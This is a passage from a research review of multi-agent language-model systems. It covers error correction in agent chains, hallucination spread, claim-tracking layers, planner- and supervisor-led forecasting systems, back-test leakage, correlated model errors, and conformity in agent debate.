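| Critic: Claude Sonnet 4 | 526 | 16 | 10 |
| Critic: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 21 | 2 |
| Critic: GPT-4o | 789 | 41 | 7 |

The first agent was wrong in 377 of the 2,104 cases. The executors corrected 101 of these answers and spoiled 11 correct ones, leaving 287 wrong. The critics corrected 78 and spoiled 19, leaving 228. Together, the two stages corrected six times as many answers as they spoiled, but each corrected only about 27% of the wrong answers it received.

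Some models had more errors to repair than others, so the raw counts do not compare them fairly. Claude was the executor in one chain that began with GPT-4o, the weakest planner, whereas Gemini never directly followed GPT-4o. If each planner made the same number of errors in every chain it led, Claude received about 161 wrong answers and repaired half, while Gemini received about 74 and repaired 14%. Claude still looks like the better executor, but by a smaller margin than in the raw counts.

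Repair also explains little of the chains' advantage over single models. Claude alone scored 58.2% on AGIEval, and a chain of three Claudes scored 89.7%. But Claude as the planner was already right in 86.6% of cases before any other agent had contributed, so most of the improvement must come from something else, such as a different prompt or answer format.

The format of the hand-off may have a much larger effect on how many correct answers a later agent replaces with wrong ones. In one chain, Gemini answered first and second and GPT-4o gave the final answer. This chain scored 98.4% on PythonIO, a set of 127 programming questions, with structured hand-offs, in which the system validated each output and passed it on in a consistent form. It scored 71.7% in a simpler version where each agent returned only a letter. Gemini alone scored 99.2%, so GPT-4o probably changed about 35 correct answers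 to wrong ones in the simpler version. Barrak did not test which feature of the structured hand-off prevented this.

### How errors change in longer answers

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a claim in a longer text can also become vaguer or more extreme, or disappear. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the previous answers.

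They split each answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). The score combines a language model's judgement with a comparison against a list of reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

The reported averages for each model match those for each position only if GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last answers may therefore have scored better partly because LLaMA-3-70B wrote them.

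Jamshidi and colleagues also tried the three models in every order. Chains ending with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it went first in the main experiment. So a later position seems to help, but the improvement is only a little over half the drop in the main three-agent chains.

Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. What happened to individual claims helps to explain how both measures could fall:

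| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Otherwise changed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Errors shrank much more often than they grew, but some of the decline came from agents deleting doubtful claims, which improves the score without supplying the correct fact. Comparing claims with a list of reference facts can also penalise a true claim that the list does not cover. A rewrite that keeps to familiar facts could therefore look more reliable while telling the reader less. With document retrieval, a single agent reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the chain's, although more of its claims counted as unsupported.

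Jamshidi and colleagues also describe a design closer to a planner-led team, in which a coordinator combines the answers of several specialists and gives less weight to those with many unsupported claims. The specialists are all the same model with different prompts, so they may share false beliefs. The paper reports no results for this design, and no separate results for inserted errors or for its chains of five and seven agents. Its evidence that errors shrink therefore comes from short chains in which every agent could revise the whole answer. A specialist that sees only its brief has much less opportunity to do so.

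### Tracking where each claim came from

A team can stop a false claim before other agents build on it by recording which agent made each claim and what supports it. Xie and colleagues built a layer between the agents that does this without changing which agents communicate with each other. The layer splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence.

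The layer has three settings for claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The fast setting forwards them with a warning. The balanced setting checks them against outside evidence only if they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide, while the strict setting checks them all.

The table gives the share of runs in which a plainly worded false statement ended up in the final output. The unprotected figures are approximate averages from a separate set of runs. In the self-review runs, each agent checked its own message before sending it.

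| System | No protection | Self-review | Fast | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 21% | 17.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| AutoGen (shared conversation) | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| LangGraph (planner-led) | 7% | 26.7% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Claim tracking clearly helped MetaGPT. AutoGen had almost no room to improve, and the planner-led system did about as well without protection as with tracking. Oddly, LangGraph did much worse with self-review than with no protection, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. If they did, comparing tracking with the unprotected runs could understate its benefit.

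The paper's headline figure is that the layer kept the final output clean in at least 89% of runs. This average includes false statements deliberately worded to seem credible, so it does not measure performance on accidental errors, although a model's own mistakes can also be worded convincingly.

Outside checks added little for the plainly worded statements, since the fast setting did nearly as well as the others without such checks. In MetaGPT, strict checking used about 53,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 17,000 for the fast setting and 10,000 for self-review.

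In another test, only 2.2% of unprotected runs ended with a clean output. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but stopped the layer from blocking or returning false claims, the share rose only to 3.1%, despite using nearly five times as many tokens. They did not run a test that removed only the record of past claims, so it is unclear how much that record adds to checking every message and sending back the errors.

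## Forecasting systems with a planner or supervisor

It is often hard to judge whether an error has grown or shrunk, because someone has to decide which claims in a text are true. Forecasts are easier to score, since the event either happens or it doesn't. Agents can also give their forecasts as probabilities, so researchers can measure both how wrong a team was and how much its members disagreed.

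In some forecasting systems, a planner divides up the work before the research begins. In others, each agent forecasts the whole question alone and a supervisor reconciles the results. The supervisor can still combine good forecasts into a bad one, but it can't give the agents a bad brief, because they finish before it starts.

### AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system with a supervisor that was developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents receive the same yes-or-no question. Each decides what to search for, follows up on what it finds and gives a probability. The supervisor reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs searches to settle them, for instance by looking up how often similar events have happened. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The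 system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts. A final calibration step moves the probability away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues also tried letting a language model merge the ten forecasts without further research, but this was less accurate than averaging them. These are the Brier scores before calibration on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting benchmark:

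| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 and 0.1199 (two reported figures) |
| A language model picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| A language model merges the forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that runs searches | 0.1125 |

Alur and colleagues conclude from the models' reasoning that the merging model gave too much weight to outliers. Suppose nine agents forecast 20% and one forecasts 70%. The average is 25%, which scores 0.0625 if the event does not happen. A supervisor that gives extra weight to the dissenter's argument might answer 40%, which scores 0.16, a larger error. The dissenter may have found something the others missed, but a supervisor that cannot search has little way to check.

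The agents' ten forecasts typically lay six to eight percentage points from their mean. This estimate comes from the scores. The average forecast beat a single forecast by 0.0042 to 0.0059, and that gain equals the variance of the forecasts.

Adding more agents would barely have improved the score. Averaging ten independent runs leaves a tenth of the run-to-run variance, so even an unlimited number of runs would lower the score only to about 0.1134. The remaining error comes from mistakes that the runs share and from the unpredictability of the events. The supervisor scored 0.1125, slightly below the 0.1134 limit, as we would expect if its searches brought in new evidence.

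This is weak evidence for the supervisor, however. Its advantage over the average is only 0.0015, less than the difference between the two figures for a single random forecast. Unlike the merging model, the supervisor with searches could look things up, and the system ignored it unless it was confident. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributed. A merging model that fell back on the average when unsure might also have done better.

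### Calibration

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving 60% to events whose true probability is nearer 85%. Their correction, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds of the forecast, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by √3. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81%, and 85% becomes 95%. The correction also moves forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further from the outcome, so it helps only if most forecasts start on the right side.

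Besides hedging, independent evidence is a reason to adjust an average. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two agents each find independent evidence that raises it to 70%. Together, the evidence supports a probability of about 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both agents had read the same article, 70% would be correct. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much evidence the agents share, which a fixed multiplier cannot take into account.

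Calibration lowered the score of the simple average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a much larger improvement than the supervisor's. But 0.1076 is also the published score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor. Alur and colleagues write that the supervisor improves the calibrated forecasts, but they don't report separate scores for those forecasts with and without it, so its contribution to the final system is unclear. Search made a bigger difference than any other step. Before supervision and calibration, the system scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with it.

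### Comparisons with people and markets

The benchmark includes forecasts from the general public and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy. Alur and colleagues also built a harder test from actively traded prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as a forecast.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | ForecastBench, 76 market questions | Active markets, 1,610 questions |
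|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.0740 | Not available |
| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1035 | Not available |
| Market price | Not available | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |

The system's scores on ForecastBench are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Applying the same kind of calibration to the superforecasters' forecasts did not put them ahead. On the 76 market questions, however, the system could see the market price. Without it, the system scored 0.085, which was still better than the market's score.

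On the harder test, the market was clearly more accurate, but a weighted average of the market's and the system's forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's errors must have differed enough from the market's for averaging to help. The test's 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they contain less information than 1,610 independent questions would.

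A system can also do well without a planner or a supervisor. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), one agent researches each question five times from scratch, keeping a running probability and a summary of the evidence. The system averages the five forecasts and calibrates the result. When the runs disagree widely, it moves the average towards a prior probability. It therefore treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, whereas AIA Forecaster's supervisor tries to resolve it.

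On 400 more recent ForecastBench questions, Murphy reports a score of 73.3 on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. A baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model, scored 69.9. Adjusted for question difficulty, the system scored 71.0 and the median superforecaster 70.9. These results show that a forecasting system can reach this level without a supervisor, but they do not show which design is better, because the questions and models differ from those in the AIA Forecaster tests.

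### A planner that assigns angles

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner directs the work from the start. After a few searches, the planner writes down its understanding of the question and the main causal factors. It then defines two to four angles, such as historical patterns or recent market movements. Each specialist, or "solver", receives the planner's notes and one angle, and searches independently. An aggregator compares the solvers' reports, runs further searches and writes the answer.

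Each specialist agent can try to answer the whole question, so one poor report does not necessarily ruin the forecast. But if the planner misunderstands how the question will be resolved, all the specialists may forecast the wrong event.

Chai and colleagues did not test the system without its planner or without its aggregator, so we can't tell how much either contributes. The closest comparison is with repeated runs of a single agent, followed by a majority vote on the answers. All the systems in this table used GPT-5.4. The first set of questions comes from the archive of FutureX, a live forecasting competition, and the second from the prediction market Polymarket. Scores are out of 100 and measure the accuracy of the chosen answers, not of probabilities.

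| System | FutureX archive, 61 questions | Polymarket, 80 questions | Average rounds of tool use (FutureX / Polymarket) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 33.1 | 58.6 | Not reported |
| Vote among three runs | 36.0 | 61.0 | 25.1 / 51.4 |
| Vote among five runs | 36.8 | 62.3 | 42.3 / 81.0 |
| Planner-led team | 39.5 | 65.0 | 34.1 / 47.1 |

The planner-led team outscored the five-run vote on both sets with fewer rounds of tool use. However, the two hardest of the four FutureX levels make up 70% of the score but contain only 27 of the 61 questions. If every question counts equally, both systems score about 55. The vote did better on the two easier levels, and the planner-led team on the two harder ones.

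Many of the hardest questions have numerical answers, such as a share price. Five agents will rarely give exactly the same number, so a majority vote is a poor way to combine their answers. The median of their answers would have been a fairer comparison.

The Polymarket result is uncertain for another reason. The planner-led team was ahead by 2.7 points, but its own score had a standard deviation of about 4 points across three runs, and Chai and colleagues ran each vote only once. The team also beat a single agent on the FutureX questions with two other models, by 12.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.9 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Those comparisons do not separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of more research.

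Two worked examples illustrate what the aggregator does. One question was about NASA's figure for the global temperature anomaly (the difference from the 1951–1980 average) in December 2025. The specialists could not open NASA's data files and chose three different ranges, so a vote would have been a three-way tie. The aggregator compared figures from two other climate agencies, worked out that NASA's was probably just below 1.095°C, and chose the correct range.

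In the other example, all three specialists correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would end the first quarter of 2026 lower than it began. Their angles were recent prices, historical patterns and economic news, but the first two relied on the same two closing prices. The index was already down 7.33% with one day left, so this evidence was nearly decisive by itself, and the second specialist's agreement added little.

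### Forecasts that do not add up

A planner can also split a question by its possible outcomes. Suppose exactly one of three companies will win a contract, and three specialists, each forecasting one company's chances, answer 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35. Each answer may be reasonable, but they sum to 1.25, and the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to 1. At these prices, a set of bets that each pay $1 if their company wins would cost $1.25 and return exactly $1.

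The planner can divide each number by 1.25 to get 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, which sum to 1, but this does not show which specialist was wrong. If the true probabilities were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, only the third specialist was wrong, and rescaling has made the other two forecasts worse.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures incoherence as the distance from the specialists' probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. With *m* exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, it is usually

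|sum of the probabilities − 1| / √*m*

In the example, the distance is 0.25 / √3, or about 0.14. Subtracting the same amount from each forecast gives the nearest coherent set, which is about 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267.

This correction does not show which specialist is faulty, but it guarantees a lower total squared error whichever company wins. Rescaling does not guarantee this. If the first company wins, rescaling raises the total squared error from 0.533 to 0.541, while equal subtraction lowers it to 0.512. The guarantee depends on the outcomes being exclusive and exhaustive. If a fourth company could win, forcing the three probabilities to sum to 1 might make them worse.

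Kotawala tested whether a planner prevents this incoherence by giving 20 questions of this kind to Claude Haiku 4.5. The planner chose one of four models to forecast each outcome and wrote the briefs. Average incoherence was 0.113, compared with 0.231 when the models were assigned at random, but the forecasts were still incoherent on all 20 questions.

Another experiment kept the planner's choice of specialists but replaced its briefs. When specialists saw only their own outcome, average incoherence was 0.519. It fell to 0.298 when they also saw the other outcomes, the other specialists' first answers and the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1. Incoherence decreased on 16 questions, stayed the same on one and increased on three. For a question with four outcomes, this fall would be like the sum of the probabilities dropping from about 2.04 to 1.60, so even the informed specialists'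 probabilities were far from coherent.

The specialists received the rule and one another's answers together, so the experiment does not show which helped. The planner's original briefs produced much lower incoherence (0.113) than either version. Kotawala lists procedural differences that may explain this but did not test them separately.

Having a language model reconcile the forecasts was also an incomplete remedy. On a separate set of 100 questions, it reduced average incoherence from 0.214 to 0.028 but made seven cases worse. Equal subtraction, with an adjustment to keep probabilities from falling below zero, removes the incoherence completely and takes almost no computation. This comparison favours the arithmetic because the constraint was supplied to it explicitly, while the language model had to infer it from the text.

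A planner can also query its specialists again. In Kotawala's tests, an advanced reasoning model that could do this produced no incoherent results in 200 cases, but it used nearly seven specialist calls per outcome, while subtraction needs only one.

Part of the incoherence comes from asking about each outcome separately, since about half of it remained when a single model made all the forecasts in separate calls. Systems in which every agent forecasts every outcome can avoid incoherence, because an average of coherent forecasts is also coherent. However, this requires many more forecasts, and coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

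### Answers that leak into back-tests

Researchers often evaluate forecasting systems with back-tests, in which a system forecasts past events as if their outcomes were unknown. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the outcomes can leak. In feature leakage, the system's input contains information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome in training.

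Restricting searches by date does not reliably prevent feature leakage, because a page with an old date may have new content. Chai and colleagues asked an agent for Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. With unrestricted web access, the agent gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three runs. With their filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

The filter, called Agentic Time Machine, uses a language model to remove search results and pages that reveal the answer or were published after the cutoff. On the 61 FutureX questions, it reduced the scores of five models from 48–69 to 23–35. A back-test without it would have measured the models' ability to find answers as much as their ability to forecast. The filter cannot remove what a model learned in training, but models without web access scored only 9–15, so they probably knew few of the answers.

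Some of the drop also comes from the filter removing legitimate evidence. In a check of 150 page visits, the filter caught all 41 leaks but blocked 14 harmless pages. In 150 search calls, it missed 2 of 26 leaks.

A less obvious problem is that the filter has access to the correct answer and blocks pages that strongly imply it. It blocked an article predicting that the film *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination, even though the article appeared before the announcement, so the agent could fairly have used it. If *Bugonia* had not been nominated, the filter would probably have allowed the same article. The filter therefore tends to remove evidence for what happened and keep evidence against it, which makes the test harder than real forecasting.

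Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of AIA Forecaster's search results contained leaked information. Removing everything their detector flagged changed the system's score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the detector had missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a manual check, and any leaks it missed would have stayed in the test. Murphy reports a similar leakage rate of 1.5% after four layers of protection.

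Even a low leak rate can distort comparisons between designs. If 1.65% of results leaked and the leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read ten results would see at least one leak on about 15% of questions, and a team that read 50 would see at least one on about 56%. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower both figures. But a team that searches more still has more chances to find a leaked answer, and a single leak that reaches the aggregator can decide the forecast. A back-test may therefore favour large teams even when their forecasting is no better.

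### Live results

Feature and parametric leakage cannot reveal a future outcome. Alur and colleagues ran AIA Forecaster on open markets over seven nights in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, but the difference is inconclusive with so few questions. Without search, it scored 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

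Chai and colleagues entered their planner-led system in four weekly rounds of FutureX in April and May 2026, where it ranked fourth, second, first and sixth. In the week it came first, the leaderboard showed no points for any listed system on the two hardest levels, so only the easier questions affected the ranking. By 17 June the system led the eight-week ranking, although the second- and third-placed systems had higher average scores. The questions change each week and the systems did not all enter the same rounds, so the averages are not directly comparable.

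The rankings also compare systems built on different models, and so can't isolate the effect of the planner. The last of the four rounds provides a better comparison, because several entries used GPT-5.4:

| System using GPT-5.4 | Live score, 56 events |
|---|---|
| Planner-led team | 46.4 |
| Vote among three runs | 45.3 |
| Single agent with search | 43.2 |
| Vote among five runs | 42.1 |

The planner-led team came first, but only about one point ahead of the three-run vote. Nearly all of that lead came from the hardest level, as in the back-test. The five-run vote did worse than a single agent, which suggests that chance can easily change the ranking in a single week.

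Chai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between back-test scores and live scores in this round. The calculation uses 11 points but only five systems, because three of them appear three times each with the same live score. The correlation is encouraging evidence for the filter, but five systems in one week are too few to show how well back-tests predict live performance.

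## Why several models give the same wrong answer

In the S&P 500 example, two specialists made the same forecast after reading the same closing prices. Models can also make the same mistake without seeing the same evidence, because they learned it from similar training text or picked it up from one another. Stopping agents from communicating can prevent only the mistakes they pick up from one another.

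### The same wrong option

Two models that are usually right will agree most of the time, so their overall agreement reveals little about whether they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option. Their data come from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

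| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models on Hugging Face agreed on their errors about seven percentage points more often when they came from the same company, and about eight points more often when they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for these similarities. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

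Models that err independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and any model that misses it picks the most tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two models that both miss the question would then agree 59% of the time, even if they chose independently. This is almost exactly the HELM average of 60%, so that average does not show that the models have some hidden connection. The cause hardly matters for a vote, since wrong answers concentrated on one option can outnumber the correct ones either way.

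Faulty answer keys may also account for some of the agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that every model answered with D, although the key listed B. As models improve, questions with faulty keys probably make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which would make accurate models look more alike in their mistakes than they are. The same paper found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but this finding is based on only 46 questions, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

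*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favours the best single model, because nobody knows which model is best until the test is over.

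At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper attributes the gap between this figure and the vote's accuracy to correlated errors. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of them. The 98.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that the models collectively knew the answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often models fail on the same questions when choosing the better of two responses. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model anyone can download and run) was only 0.07. On this test, using leading models from different companies therefore did little to reduce shared errors, though some pairs of models did fail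 on largely different questions.

Models also make similar errors when they estimate quantities, even though they have no tempting wrong options to choose from. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous answers inflated this figure, but measures that limit their influence still gave 0.64 to 0.67. The paper lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

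When models share judgements, the same person can also be rejected by many separate systems. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well real résumés matched real job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used one model. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure reflects correct judgements that the models shared as well as mistakes.

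### Correlated forecasts

Forecasts allow a finer comparison because each error has a size and a direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models saw each question and its background but could not search. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The questions had already resolved, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. Excluding the 27% of questions whose outcomes seemed to have leaked raised the correlation to 0.78.

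The correlation between the three models' errors is much weaker evidence than it seems for Spiro's conclusion that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters ignore the question and write down unrelated random numbers, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, higher than that of the three models, because both errors are negative when the event happens and positive when it does not.

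The gain from averaging gives a better idea of how much the models differ, since, as noted earlier, it equals the variance of their forecasts. To see why, let *y* be the outcome, *f*ᵢ the forecast of member *i*, and *f̄* the average forecast. Each member's error has two parts:

*f*ᵢ − *y* = (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

mean of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² = mean of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² + (*f̄* − *y*)²

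The cross term, 2(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)(*f̄* − *y*), averages to zero because the members' deviations from their mean add up to zero. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If three members forecast 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. The variance of their forecasts is 0.06, so the squared error of the average forecast is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

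The same calculation can be done for Spiro's models using the published scores, biases and correlations. The models' Brier scores average 0.175 and the spread of their forecasts is about 0.026, so an average of the three forecasts would score about 0.150, better than the best single model, Claude, at 0.161. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between two models' forecasts on the same question was 25 to 30 percentage points, which is large for models that supposedly act as a single oracle.

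The models shared some error that averaging could not remove. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. The calculated score of 0.150 is also far worse than the Metaculus community's 0.084. Some of that gap may be due to missing information, because none of the models could look up the news.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and once the analysis allowed for this, the movement towards the models was no longer statistically significant. For every ten points between the models'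 forecast and the community's original one, the community moved an estimated 0.2 points towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

This result does not rule out a small influence. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. The three models also did not exist in February 2023, so the test uses their forecasts as stand-ins for the answers people could have got from ChatGPT then.

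A further test compared the topics on which people and models were biased. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics, the change could easily be due to chance.

### Similar answers when no answer is wrong

Many of the writing tasks given to a planner-led system have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. The study converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared pairs of responses by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts.

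In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word, as when two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering. When they plotted metaphors about time, most fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

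Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores need a better baseline. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. A score of 0.8 is far above the score of about 0.11 for responses to unrelated requests, but much closer to the median of 0.70 to 0.72 that they found for answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

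Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The corresponding figure for all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* was 61%, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The eight models among the 50 most similar responses are also hard to interpret. If the models were completely indistinguishable, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number would be about 22, so eight is closer to full separation than to full mixing. (They describe the lower end of this scale as "collapse", but a value of 1 would mean that one model supplied all the similar responses.)

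Counting how often each idea appears gives clearer evidence than measuring how similar the responses are. In a new set of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used a weaver, while many other comparisons each appeared rarely. The responses were therefore concentrated on one idea rather than split into two main groups. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, however, and rewording the request increased the measured variety.

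Neither paper compares the models' responses with human ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Text similarity could be a misleading measure of homogenisation in a system that writes thousands of investment reports, because reports with the same headings and phrases may recommend different shares, and reports with different wording may recommend the same one. Counting distinct recommendations would measure the kind of homogenisation that matters to investors.

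### When agents read one another's answers

Discussion can make agents more alike by spreading either a correct answer or a wrong one. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models by current standards. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasons in two further rounds and could change its own answer. A majority vote determined the group's answer before and after the discussion.

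The experiment tested ten groups on common-sense questions, MMLU exam questions and school mathematics problems, with 100 questions per task and five repetitions. The table shows the percentage of correct votes before and after discussion for five of the groups.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
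| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across ten groups and three tasks, discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases. It lowered accuracy in every group on the common-sense questions, but raised it in six of the ten groups on mathematics, where a correct solution may be easier to recognise. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The group with one of each model gained from discussion on two tasks, but a single GPT-4o-mini agent scored higher than that group on all three.

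Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. This difference partly depends on how many answers start out right. If 80 agents are right and 20 are wrong, and 5% of the right agents and 15% of the wrong ones switch, four answers become wrong and three become right. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the direction of the changes.

Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it, which is consistent with conformity. This could also be reasonable, since an agent that cannot check an answer should be less confident in it when both other agents reject it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reliably help, and in many cases they abandoned correct answers more often.

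In Barrak's three-agent chains, however, later agents repaired six times as many answers as they spoiled. Those chains used larger models, and the system checked the format of each hand-off. Wynn and colleagues, by contrast, told agents to use the others' reasoning as additional advice. The effect of seeing another answer therefore seems to depend on how well the model can judge it and how the system presents it.

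Stronger models also did better in a forecasting experiment. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three agents on 202 Metaculus questions. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while same-model groups contained three copies of one of them. Each agent made a forecast, read the other two agents' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median.

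In some runs all three agents received the same three summaries of background information, and in others each received a different one. The scores are log losses, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
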